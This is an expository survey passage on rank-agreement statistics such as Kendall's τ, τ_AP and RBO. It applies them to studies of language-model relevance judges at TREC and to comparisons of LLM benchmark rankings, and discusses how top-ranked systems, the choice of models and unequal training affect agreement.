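
If replacing one competent person with another gives a τ of about 0.9, it makes little sense to demand a higher τ from a cheaper method. Researchers turned this argument into a rule of thumb. Yilmaz and colleagues noted in 2008 that people often considered rankings with a τ of at least 0.9 "effectively equivalent", and that many papers on cheaper evaluation aimed for this value.

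τ depends on the list of systems, so the same judge can pass the threshold with one list and fail it with another. Sanderson and Soboroff (2007) reported in *Problems with Kendall's Tau* that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed.

A τ near 0.9 can also hide serious errors at the top of a ranking, as Yilmaz and colleagues found in TREC-8, where people made all the judgments. They ranked the systems using only documents that at least one system had placed in its top six, and compared the result with the official ranking. τ was 0.898 over all systems, just below the threshold of 0.9, and 0.909 among the ten worst. Among the ten best it was 0.156, with 19 of the 45 pairs reversed, so the method was close to useless for ordering the best systems.

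Fernandes and Pereira (October 2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns choices and scores instead of text. On two collections of Brazilian legal and legislative documents, Jev's grades matched those of human experts 55% and 65% of the time. The rankings based on Jev's grades had a τ between 0.90 and 0.93 with those based on the human grades. Fernandes and Pereira called the rankings equivalent, citing Voorhees's threshold.

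With so few systems, one reversed pair can decide whether τ meets the 0.9 threshold. One collection had 15 systems, or 105 pairs, and the lowest τ, 0.90, corresponds to five reversed pairs. A sixth would have lowered it to 0.89. The 95% interval for this τ, calculated with Fisher's formula, is 0.79 to 0.95. This interval may be too narrow, because eight of the 15 systems were versions of the same keyword-search method with different settings or text fields.

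### A language model as judge at TREC 2024

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested a language-model judge during a TREC evaluation. Nineteen teams searched 113.5 million passages of web text and submitted 77 runs (a run is one system's complete set of results). The 301 queries came from recent Bing searches, and the organisers released them only a few weeks before the deadline, so the judge was unlikely to have seen relevance labels for them in training.

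The judge was UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of a method that Microsoft uses for Bing. Its prompt gives a language model, here GPT-4o, one query, one passage and definitions of the four grades. The prompt also contains instructions to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy the passage is, and then to return a single grade.

NIST's assessors chose which queries to judge and completed 27 in the traditional way, with an average of 332 passages per query. UMBRELA graded the same passages. The study reports τ for the whole leaderboard and the average τ when the systems are ranked on each query separately.

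| Score | τ, all 27 queries together | Average τ on a single query |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 (share of relevant passages found) | 0.929 | 0.829 |

On a single query, a τ of 0.553 means that about 22% of pairs are reversed. Averaging over the 27 queries reduces this to 5.5%, because many of the differences between UMBRELA and the assessors cancel out. UMBRELA also gave higher grades than the assessors did. Of the passages it gave the top grade, the assessors gave 263 the same grade and 384 the grade below. If a judge raises every system's score equally, the order of the systems doesn't change.

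The organisers concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". On other queries, they also tried two mixed methods. In the first, assessors saw only the passages that UMBRELA had not rejected. In the second, assessors corrected UMBRELA's grades. Neither method seemed to bring the rankings closer together.

The second mixed method also shows that the leaderboard's τ depends little on individual grades. When the assessors started from UMBRELA's grades, their average per-query τ with UMBRELA was 0.718, compared with 0.553 when they worked independently. But τ for the whole leaderboard was 0.867, slightly lower than the 0.890 from independent judging. The queries differed, so this small drop may be chance.

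The number of queries mattered more. τ averaged 0.768 with random sets of nine of the 27 queries and 0.811 with sets of 18. The share of reversed pairs therefore fell from 11.6% with nine queries to 9.5% with 18 and 5.5% with all 27. Random disagreements would average out at roughly this rate, so human judgments on more queries would probably raise τ further, but they would not remove a consistent bias for or against a particular kind of system.

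### The order of the best systems

Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz disputed the organisers' conclusion in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. They pointed out that Guglielmo Faggioli and colleagues had found a similar τ, 0.86, with GPT-3.5 in 2023, and had argued against giving up human assessors. Clarke and Dietz also found the fall in τ among the best systems described earlier, and their January 2026 revision gives these values:

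| Systems | τ | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | 5.5% |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

Another passage gives 0.84 for the top 60, a difference of about nine pairs out of 1,770.

Some of this fall is expected because good systems have similar scores. In a rough calculation that assumes the human and UMBRELA scores follow a joint normal distribution with a τ of 0.89, τ is about 0.85 among the top 60 of 75 systems and about 0.75 among the top 20. Clarke and Dietz's result for the top 60 matches this calculation, but they found a τ of only 0.51 for the top 20.

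One possible explanation is that the best systems are closer together than a normal distribution implies, which is plausible because strong teams often use similar components. Another is that UMBRELA may make larger errors on the best systems, for example by favouring those that rank passages with a similar language model. The human ranking is also uncertain because it is based on only 27 queries. Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.23 to 0.71 for the top 20.

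Clarke and Dietz also argue, independently of these numbers, that an automatic judge is itself a kind of search system, because grading a passage for relevance is the same task that a search system performs when it ranks passages. If a new system recognises good passages better than the judge does, the judge may penalise it for ranking them correctly. Human assessors can be wrong too, but search engines exist to serve people.

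They also simulated every system using the judge's labels to reorder its results. The systems improved according to the human assessors as well, so developers have a legitimate reason to build in a similar model. But the judge and the assessors then agreed less about the ranking, especially near the top, and the judge's scores for the best systems were far too high. A τ measured on today's systems may therefore not hold for later ones.

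### Five years of TREC data

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, checked the top of the leaderboard with τ_AP and RBO, which penalise errors there more heavily than errors lower down. They used data from TREC's Deep Learning Track for 2019 to 2023. For each year, people had judged 43 to 82 queries and GPT-4 had labelled another 146 to 618.

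| Year | Systems | τ, nDCG | τ_AP, nDCG | RBO, nDCG | τ, average precision | τ_AP, average precision | RBO, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 2020 | 59 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 2021 | 63 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 2022 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2023 | 35 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

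Otero and colleagues conclude that labels from a language model cannot identify the best systems. The average precision results support this, but two of the nDCG results do not. Otero and colleagues set RBO's parameter p to 0.7, which gives first place alone a weight of 0.3. The RBO of 0.97 in 2021 is therefore possible only if both rankings have the same top three systems in the same order. The RBO of 0.93 in 2019 means that at least the first two places matched.

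In the other three years, RBO under nDCG was between 0.54 and 0.69. Swapping only the top two systems would give an RBO of 0.70, so the top system probably differed between the two sets of labels. τ would have been a poor indicator of this, since the year with the highest τ, 2020, had the lowest RBO, and the year with the lowest τ, 2019, had one of the two highest.

The scoring formula also made a large difference. In 2019, RBO was 0.93 under nDCG and 0.11 under average precision, with the same systems, queries and labels. An evaluator who tests a judge with one formula can't assume that the result holds for another.

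The human and GPT-4 labels also cover different queries, so these comparisons change both the judge and the query set. A system that does well on one set may do worse on the other, regardless of who judges them. To isolate the effect of the judge, the study would need human and GPT-4 labels for the same queries, or a second human-judged set of queries to show how much the rankings change between sets.

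The same problem affects their significance tests. With nDCG and equal numbers of queries, the GPT-4 labels gave significant differences for 36% to 67% of the pairs that did not differ significantly under the human labels. Otero and colleagues call these false positives. But two systems that really differ may show no significant difference because the sample is small. If a test on a sample of that size has a 50% chance of detecting the difference, a test on a second sample will detect it half the time even when the first test missed it and the same person judged both samples. Some of the reported false positives are therefore likely to be real differences.

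### Comparing the language model with a second person

The fairest test of an automatic judge is whether it agrees with the human assessors as well as another person would. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks this comparison because they didn't have the money or time to have several people judge the same queries. UMBRELA's τ of 0.51 on the top 20 systems would be as good as can be expected if rankings based on two people's judgments had a τ of about 0.5, but clearly worse than a second person's if they reached 0.8.

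Parry and colleagues provide a human comparison for the 2019 Deep Learning Track. Eight retrieval researchers re-judged passages for its 43 queries, two per query. They judged every passage that the original assessors had graded 1 or higher and a sample of the rest. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* had tested several language models on the same collection, also using nDCG@10.

| Judge compared with the original assessors | τ | ρ | Agreement on grades (κ) |
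|---|---|---|---|
| New human judges | 0.879 | 0.972 | 0.11 to 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.893 | 0.974 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.894 | 0.975 | 0.11 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.862 | 0.964 | 0.05 |

The last column gives Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Replacing the original assessors with GPT-4o changed the leaderboard, as measured by τ and ρ, about as much as replacing them with other people did. The comparison is not exact, because Parry and colleagues included newer search systems and calculated κ on a smaller selection of passages. Their judges also had to infer what the searcher wanted from the short query alone. For example, "dog day afternoon meaning" could refer to a film or to the phrase.

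However, the table also shows that τ over the whole list is an easy test to pass. FLAN-T5-large has fewer than a billion parameters and its grades matched the assessors' barely more often than chance, yet its τ was only 0.017 below that of the new human judges. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* reports a similar result on the 2023 data, where FLAN-T5-large had a κ of 0.06 and a τ of 0.87. On the 2020 data it fell well behind, with a τ of 0.72 compared with 0.94 for GPT-4o. Anyone who validates a judge by τ alone should therefore include a deliberately weak judge, to check whether τ can distinguish the two.

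The new human labels also changed the positions of some of the best systems. Systems that use large language models, or that learned from the output of such models, moved more than most. Parry and colleagues also scored their own judges against the original labels, as if the judges were search systems. Ranking passages by the judges' average grade gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81, while the leading search systems reach 0.78 to 0.80. On this collection, the original labels can no longer distinguish the best systems from people who have read the passages. Labels from a second person would probably reorder those systems too.

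So agreement among the leaders at TREC 2024 may be low partly because they are hard for anyone to rank. To find out how much this matters, the organisers could have two people and the language model judge the same passages, then calculate τ among the top 20 systems for each pair of judges. Until someone does this, an automatic judge is a reasonable way to sort a long list of systems, but a developer who claims to have beaten the best system should have people judge the results on which the two systems differ.

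### Judging whole answers

Many search tools now write an answer with citations instead of returning a list of passages, and language models increasingly grade those answers. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for these language-model judges, built from three TREC 2025 tracks. DRAGUN systems write reports that help readers decide whether to trust a news article, and RAG and RAGTIME systems write longer answers to queries. The benchmark compares each judge's leaderboard with the track's official one.

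The study tested two language models released in 2024 (Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) and a simple formula that gives higher scores to answers that contain words from the query and are a reasonable length. The RAGTIME columns use the official score for how many of the expected facts an answer covers.

| Judge | DRAGUN τ | DRAGUN τ_AP | RAG τ | RAG τ_AP | RAGTIME τ | RAGTIME τ_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
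| Simple formula | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

All these values are well below the 0.89 at TREC 2024. On DRAGUN and RAG, the language models put between a quarter and a third of the pairs in the opposite order. This may be partly because they measured something different. On RAG, for example, the models rated how relevant an answer was, while the official score counts the important facts in it. Newer models may also do better. Again, without a second human judge, the achievable level of agreement is unknown.

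On DRAGUN, the best judge depends on the coefficient. The simple formula has the highest τ and the lowest τ_AP, so it ordered more pairs correctly overall but did worse near the top. With 28 systems, its lead in τ over Qwen2.5 is about 19 of 378 pairs. Someone who wants to identify the best systems has reason to prefer Qwen2.5.

The RAGTIME values are the highest in the table, but they measure agreement between language-model judges, because the official RAGTIME scores come from Auto-ARGUE, an automatic tool that uses Llama 3.3. The judges may share the same mistakes, so a high τ here is not evidence that a language model can replace people. Farzi and colleagues suggest that Auto-ARGUE's use of Llama 3.3 is why Llama 3.1 agreed with the official scores more closely than Qwen2.5 did, although the gap in τ is only 0.02.

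## Studies that compare one benchmark's ranking with another's

When evaluators compare two benchmarks, neither ranking is the standard for judging the other. The rankings may disagree because of error or because the benchmarks test different abilities. More test questions would reduce the error but would not remove a real difference in what the benchmarks test.

Agreement between two rankings is also ambiguous, because the benchmarks may test different skills. Large, recent models beat small, old ones at almost everything, so a chemistry benchmark and a storytelling benchmark can rank a list that mixes both kinds of model in much the same order.

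In 1904, Spearman also published a way to separate error from a difference in abilities. Suppose each benchmark has two equivalent versions, and scores on the two versions correlate at 0.9 for one benchmark and 0.8 for the other. These correlations are the benchmarks' *reliabilities*. Random error then limits the correlation between the benchmarks to √(0.9 × 0.8) = 0.85, even if they test the same ability. An observed correlation of 0.60 would correspond to 0.60/0.85 = 0.71 between error-free scores, so error would explain only part of the shortfall from 1. The correction is for Pearson correlations. It is approximate for ρ and does not apply to τ.

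### General strength and the choice of models

Researchers often defend a new benchmark by showing that it agrees with an established one. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call this practice *benchmark agreement testing* in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* They collected results for more than 200 models on over 40 benchmarks, up to January 2024. The models are old now, but later studies have run into the same problems.

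In one experiment, Perlitz and colleagues used Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) as the reference for three other benchmarks: MMLU; BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks; and AlpacaEval, in which a language model grades how well others follow instructions. They calculated τ between Chatbot Arena and each benchmark over Chatbot Arena's top 15, top 10 and top 5 models. The values changed with the number of models, and benchmarks that agreed well over a wide range of models often agreed poorly over the few best.

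They also compared groups of models ranked next to each other with random groups of the same size. The groups of adjacent models had a lower τ, and the difference grew as the groups got smaller. When they split the models by quality, the average τ was just under 0.5 among the weakest, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 among the best.

τ also varied widely with the choice of reference benchmark. Chatbot Arena had a τ of 0.87 with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, but only 0.36 with Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages several question sets. Each value came from 20 randomly chosen models.

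Some of this variation must come from the choice of models rather than the benchmarks. AlpacaEval had a τ of 0.82 with the Arena, so the two ordered 9% of model pairs differently. MT-Bench had a τ of 0.87 with the Arena, so those two differed on 6.5%. If AlpacaEval and MT-Bench order a pair differently, one of them must also disagree with the Arena. If all three ranked the same models without ties, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench could therefore differ on at most 15.5% of the pairs, and their τ would be at least 0.69. The reported value is 0.57, so the three τ values almost certainly come from different sets of models.

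Perlitz and colleagues make four main recommendations, which they built into a software package called BenchBench:

- Combine several suitable benchmarks into one reference by averaging each model's win rate against the others.
- Use at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range.
- Report agreement for groups of different sizes, such as 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.
- Replace fixed thresholds such as 0.8 with a comparison. A benchmark passes if its agreement with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks.

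Combining their advice on references, models and thresholds cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. This makes the results more repeatable but not necessarily more correct. The comparative threshold is also lenient, because if agreement values are roughly normally distributed, about 84% of benchmarks will pass it, however poorly they all agree. Drawing models from the whole range raises τ by adding pairs that are easy to rank, so the figures for neighbouring models are the most useful of those they recommend.

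A more recent collection of results shows the same effect of range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median ρ of 0.73 across pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks. Its summary gives a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Its notes on the analysis swap the two medians and give the number of benchmarks as 15. If the summary is right, being in the same category raises the correlation surprisingly little.

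Epoch AI warns that release dates have a large influence on these values. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024. Its rankings may correlate less with those of other benchmarks simply because its models are more alike. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. With five models, moving one from first place to last lowers ρ from 1 to 0.

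### Unequal preparation for the test

Models may also rank differently on two benchmarks because some of them were trained on more questions like those in one of the benchmarks. Such a model will do well on that benchmark even if it is weaker in general. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested how much disagreement this causes by giving every model the same training before the test.

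They used 24 benchmarks and 61 models from six families. The models had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They first ranked the models as released, then trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, and ranked the models again on the test questions.

| | As released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
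| Average τ over all 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| τ among nine language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| τ between two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| τ of NQ-Open, a trivia benchmark, with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variance explained by the first principal component | 70% | 86% |

The first principal component is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Equal training raised τ for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks and cut the average share of reversed model pairs from 24% to 12%. The preprint of the same title by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) reports a slightly smaller rise in τ, from 0.51 to 0.74. The preprint used fixed training settings, whereas the published version tried three learning rates for each model, so better training may explain some of the difference.

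Zhang and colleagues conclude that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. Different abilities alone can't easily explain the result, since the rankings moved closer together even though each copy was trained for only one benchmark. But some of the improvement may come from less random reordering. A small model that has not been trained on a test's format may score close to chance, which makes its rank mostly luck. Training raises its score and spreads the models' scores out, so the same amount of random error reverses the order of fewer pairs.

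To check whether the extra training had created a new order or revealed an existing one, the researchers also ranked the models before that training by how well they predicted ordinary text written in 2025. For base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, this ranking had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after training, so most of the order already existed. For models that had learned to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51.

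The order that the benchmarks share largely reflects the models' general strength. The first principal component rises with training compute, and the largest model in the study has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. An average τ of 0.76 over such a wide range doesn't show that the benchmarks agree on the best few models.

Equal training also changes what the ranking measures, from how good the models are as released to how good they are after practice. A company that plans to train a model further for its own task needs to know which model would be best after practice. Someone who will use a model as released should rank the models as released, because a model that has already practised the task really is better for that person. The method also requires training questions and models that outsiders can train, which rules out many commercial models.

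### Translated and native tests in five languages

Evaluators often translate an English benchmark when they have no good test in another language. Thellmann and colleagues checked whether this works for Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They ranked 29 models on machine translations of MMLU (about 2,800 questions per language) and on tests written in those languages.

| Native test | Questions | τ_b (95% interval) | Shared top 5 | Shared top 3 |
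|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov: Swedish university entrance and medical licensing exams | 545 | 0.89 (0.78–0.96) | 5 | 1 |
| Exam-ET: Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 0.88 (0.78–0.96) | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE-LT: Lithuanian exams | 534 | 0.87 (0.79–0.93) | 5 | 1 |
| NRK-Quiz: Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 3,600 | 0.85 (0.76–0.92) | 4 | 1 |
| DanishCitizenTest: citizenship and residence exams | 668 | 0.82 (0.73–0.90) | 3 | 1 |
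| INCLUDE-ET: Estonian exams | 224 | 0.72 (0.58–0.83) | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts: people and events in Sweden | 1,292 | 0.51 (0.25–0.74) | 3 | 1 |

The intervals come from resampling the models. The share of reversed pairs runs from about 5% for Skolprov to about 25% for SwedishFacts.

Skolprov and translated MMLU have the same top five, so J_5 is 1, but their top threes share only one model, so J_3 is 0.2. One is the minimum, because any two sets of three drawn from the same five models must overlap. J_3 is no higher for the pairing with the highest τ_b than for the pairing with the lowest. A Swedish company could use translated MMLU to shortlist five models for exam-like work, but it would need a native test to choose among them.

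The 31 questions in the Danish test that need no local knowledge produced the opposite pattern. Thellmann and colleagues compared the model ranking on these questions with the ranking on the MMLU questions that also need none. τ_b was only 0.66, but the top three and the top five both matched completely. They suggest that the best models were strong enough to keep their places despite the noise of such a short test, while the others swapped places by chance.

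Ties may have contributed to the match. A 31-question test has only 32 possible scores, and the study let tied models share a place, so its "top three" could contain more than three models. The choice of questions may also matter. Only one of the top three matched on the full Danish test, which is much less noisy. If strong models simply kept their places across tests, the top three should have matched on the full test too, unless the 637 questions about Denmark favour different models.

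### Testing for more than general strength

Even the high τ_b values are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the models differ so much in size. Seven have at most 1.7 billion parameters, seven have 7 to 9 billion, eight have 15 to 32 billion and seven have at least 70 billion. If two tests both ranked these four groups by size but ordered the models within each group at random, they would agree on all 315 pairs from different groups and about half of the 91 pairs within groups, giving a τ of about 0.78.

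Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether translated MMLU predicts native scores better than general strength does. They fitted two regressions for each native test:

baseline: native score = a + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × Belebele score

extended: native score = a + b₁ × log(parameters) + b₂ × Belebele score + b₃ × translated MMLU score

Belebele is a reading test, which they gave in the same language. Let R² be the share of the variation in native scores that a regression explains. The test of whether MMLU adds anything is

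F = (R²_extended − R²_baseline) / ((1 − R²_extended)/25)

where 25 is the number of models minus the four coefficients in the extended regression. For Skolprov, F is 0.128/(0.016/25) = 200, which is overwhelming evidence. For SwedishFacts, F is 0.035/(0.612/25) = 1.4, which gives p = 0.24.

| Native test | Baseline R² | Extended R² | Share of the remainder that MMLU explains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
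| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.984 | 89% | robust |
| INCLUDE-LT | 0.890 | 0.965 | 69% | robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.975 | 62% | robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.979 | 53% | robust |
| INCLUDE-ET | 0.818 | 0.877 | 32% | marginal |
| DanishCitizenTest | 0.951 | 0.960 | 18% | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.388 | 5% | none |

Thellmann and colleagues call a result robust if F is significant, the resampling interval for b₃ excludes zero, and the result stays significant whichever of the 17 model families they leave out. A marginal result has a significant F but fails at least one of the other checks.

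The Danish test has a τ_b of 0.82 with MMLU, but the regression shows that most of this agreement is about which models are generally strong. Model size and reading scores already explain 95% of the variation in the Danish test's scores, and MMLU explains only 18% of what is left. This small remaining effect is no longer significant when the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models are left out.

Size and a reading test are rough measures of general strength, so translated MMLU might improve the prediction by measuring general strength better, not because its content resembles that of the native test. To check this, the researchers added each model's English MMLU score to both regressions. Translated MMLU still improved the prediction significantly for six of the seven tests, so it carries information that the English version lacks. The evidence for SwedishFacts was weak and mixed, since p was 0.092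 but the interval for b₃ lay just above zero.

Local content alone may not explain the poor result for SwedishFacts. The study's automatic classification marked 98% of its questions as dependent on local or cultural knowledge, but it also marked 86% of those in NRK-Quiz, where the evidence was robust. The format could also be the cause, since SwedishFacts is the only test that asks for free answers instead of offering choices. Asking the same questions about Sweden in both formats would show whether the content or the format matters.

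INCLUDE-ET may have a different problem. It has only 224 questions, which Thellmann and colleagues suspect lowered its τ_b. Anyone with their data could test this by drawing random sets of 224 questions from the longer Estonian test, Exam-ET. If τ_b with translated MMLU fell from 0.88 to around 0.72, length alone would be enough to explain INCLUDE-ET's lower τ_b.

### Ranking models by a general factor

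Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, estimated general strength from the answers of over 4,000 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer depends on a general factor, which affects every question, and on a factor specific to the question's benchmark. The estimates also account for each model's size, training type and submitter.

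They then compared the leaderboard's ranking with the ranking on the general factor. Overall agreement was fairly high, with a ρ of 0.86 and a τ of 0.66. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%, whereas shuffling the top tenth at random would have left about four. Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there.

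Hardy and colleagues take this as a sign that noise strongly affects the top of the leaderboard. That is plausible, but the general factor is not the true ranking either. It leaves out skills that matter on only one benchmark, such as following instructions exactly, and those skills may be why a model ranks high on the leaderboard. The estimates also use model size, so if two models give the same answers, the larger one will probably rank higher. A company that needs a small model for one kind of task would learn little from a model's rank on the general factor.

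### When the choice of models reverses the correlation

On the same leaderboard, the correlation between two benchmarks can be positive or negative depending on which models are included. Sha and Zhao (2026) compared MATH, a set of difficult maths problems, with MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, in *BenchScope*. They found that ρ was about 0.5 over all 4,576 models but −0.635 over 188 models, most of them well known. Within this smaller group, models that ranked high on one benchmark tended to rank low on the other.

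Differences in size can cause such a reversal. Suppose two small models score 10 and 20 on maths and 30 and 20 on stories, while two large models score 50 and 60 on maths and 60 and 50 on stories. Within each size, the model that is better at maths is worse at stories, so ρ is −1. Over all four models, ρ is 0.6, because the large models are better at both.

The way the 188 models were selected or trained probably explains more of the reversal on the leaderboard than their size does, although Sha and Zhao attribute most of it to the different mix of sizes in the two groups. After they adjusted for size, the correlation was still 0.32 in the full list (using the 3,502 models of known size) and −0.625 among the 188, so the gap between the two groups narrowed only from about 1.14 to 0.95.

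A negative correlation is a problem for anyone who averages benchmarks, as Perlitz and colleagues recommend for a reference. If two benchmarks have standardised scores with a Pearson correlation of r, their average has a correlation with each of them of

√((1 + r)/2)

Sha and Zhao prove that no other positive weights give an average that correlates more strongly with both benchmarks at once than equal weights do. When the correlation between the two benchmarks is r = −0.635, the equally weighted average has a correlation of only 0.43 with each, so it is a poor guide to either ability. The figure rises to 0.99 when r = 0.96, which is roughly the correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro, the leaderboard's two most similar benchmarks.

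The top model in an averaged ranking can also change when little else does. After MMLU-Pro was removed, the new ranking had a τ of 0.946 with the original leaderboard and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth. With only three of the six benchmarks left, τ was still 0.837, but only five of the top ten remained, so J_10 was 0.33. Reusing the same scores in both rankings inflates all these values.

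### Grouping datasets that rank models alike

If benchmarks disagree because different kinds of model do well on them, it should be possible to sort the benchmarks into groups with similar rankings. Wang and colleagues tried this with nine networks of linked data. They sorted the networks into three groups of three by curvature, a measure of shape that is negative for tree-like networks, and compared the top three of 12 models on each network.

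The earlier comparison of J_3 with ρ came from this experiment, in which J_3 averaged 0.567 within the groups and 0.159 between them. With all models below the top three tied, τ showed an equally clear gap, at 0.512 within the groups and 0.031 between them. J_3, ρ and τ all depend on which models reach the top three, so they are not separate pieces of evidence here. The ρ and τ values also don't describe agreement over the whole list.

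There are 280 ways to divide nine networks into three groups of three. The researchers tried them all, and the grouping by curvature had the largest gap between within-group and between-group agreement on every measure, so p = 1/280, or 0.004. This is a good test because it doesn't assume that the pairs of networks are independent, though it does assume that the researchers chose the grouping before they saw the rankings.

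All three networks in the near-zero curvature group link scientific papers by citation, and they have the same top three models, so J_3 is 1 for each pair. The six pairs in the other two groups must then average about 0.35, which is still above 0.159 but by much less. Similar subject matter could explain the agreement within the citation group as well as similar geometry does.

A second experiment gave weaker support. Wang and colleagues ranked six other models, which were pretrained on several networks and then given only one labelled example per class. The grouping by curvature was in the best 5% of the 280 groupings on ρ and the best 6.1% on τ. A stronger test would use new networks from varied fields and sort them by curvature before running the models.
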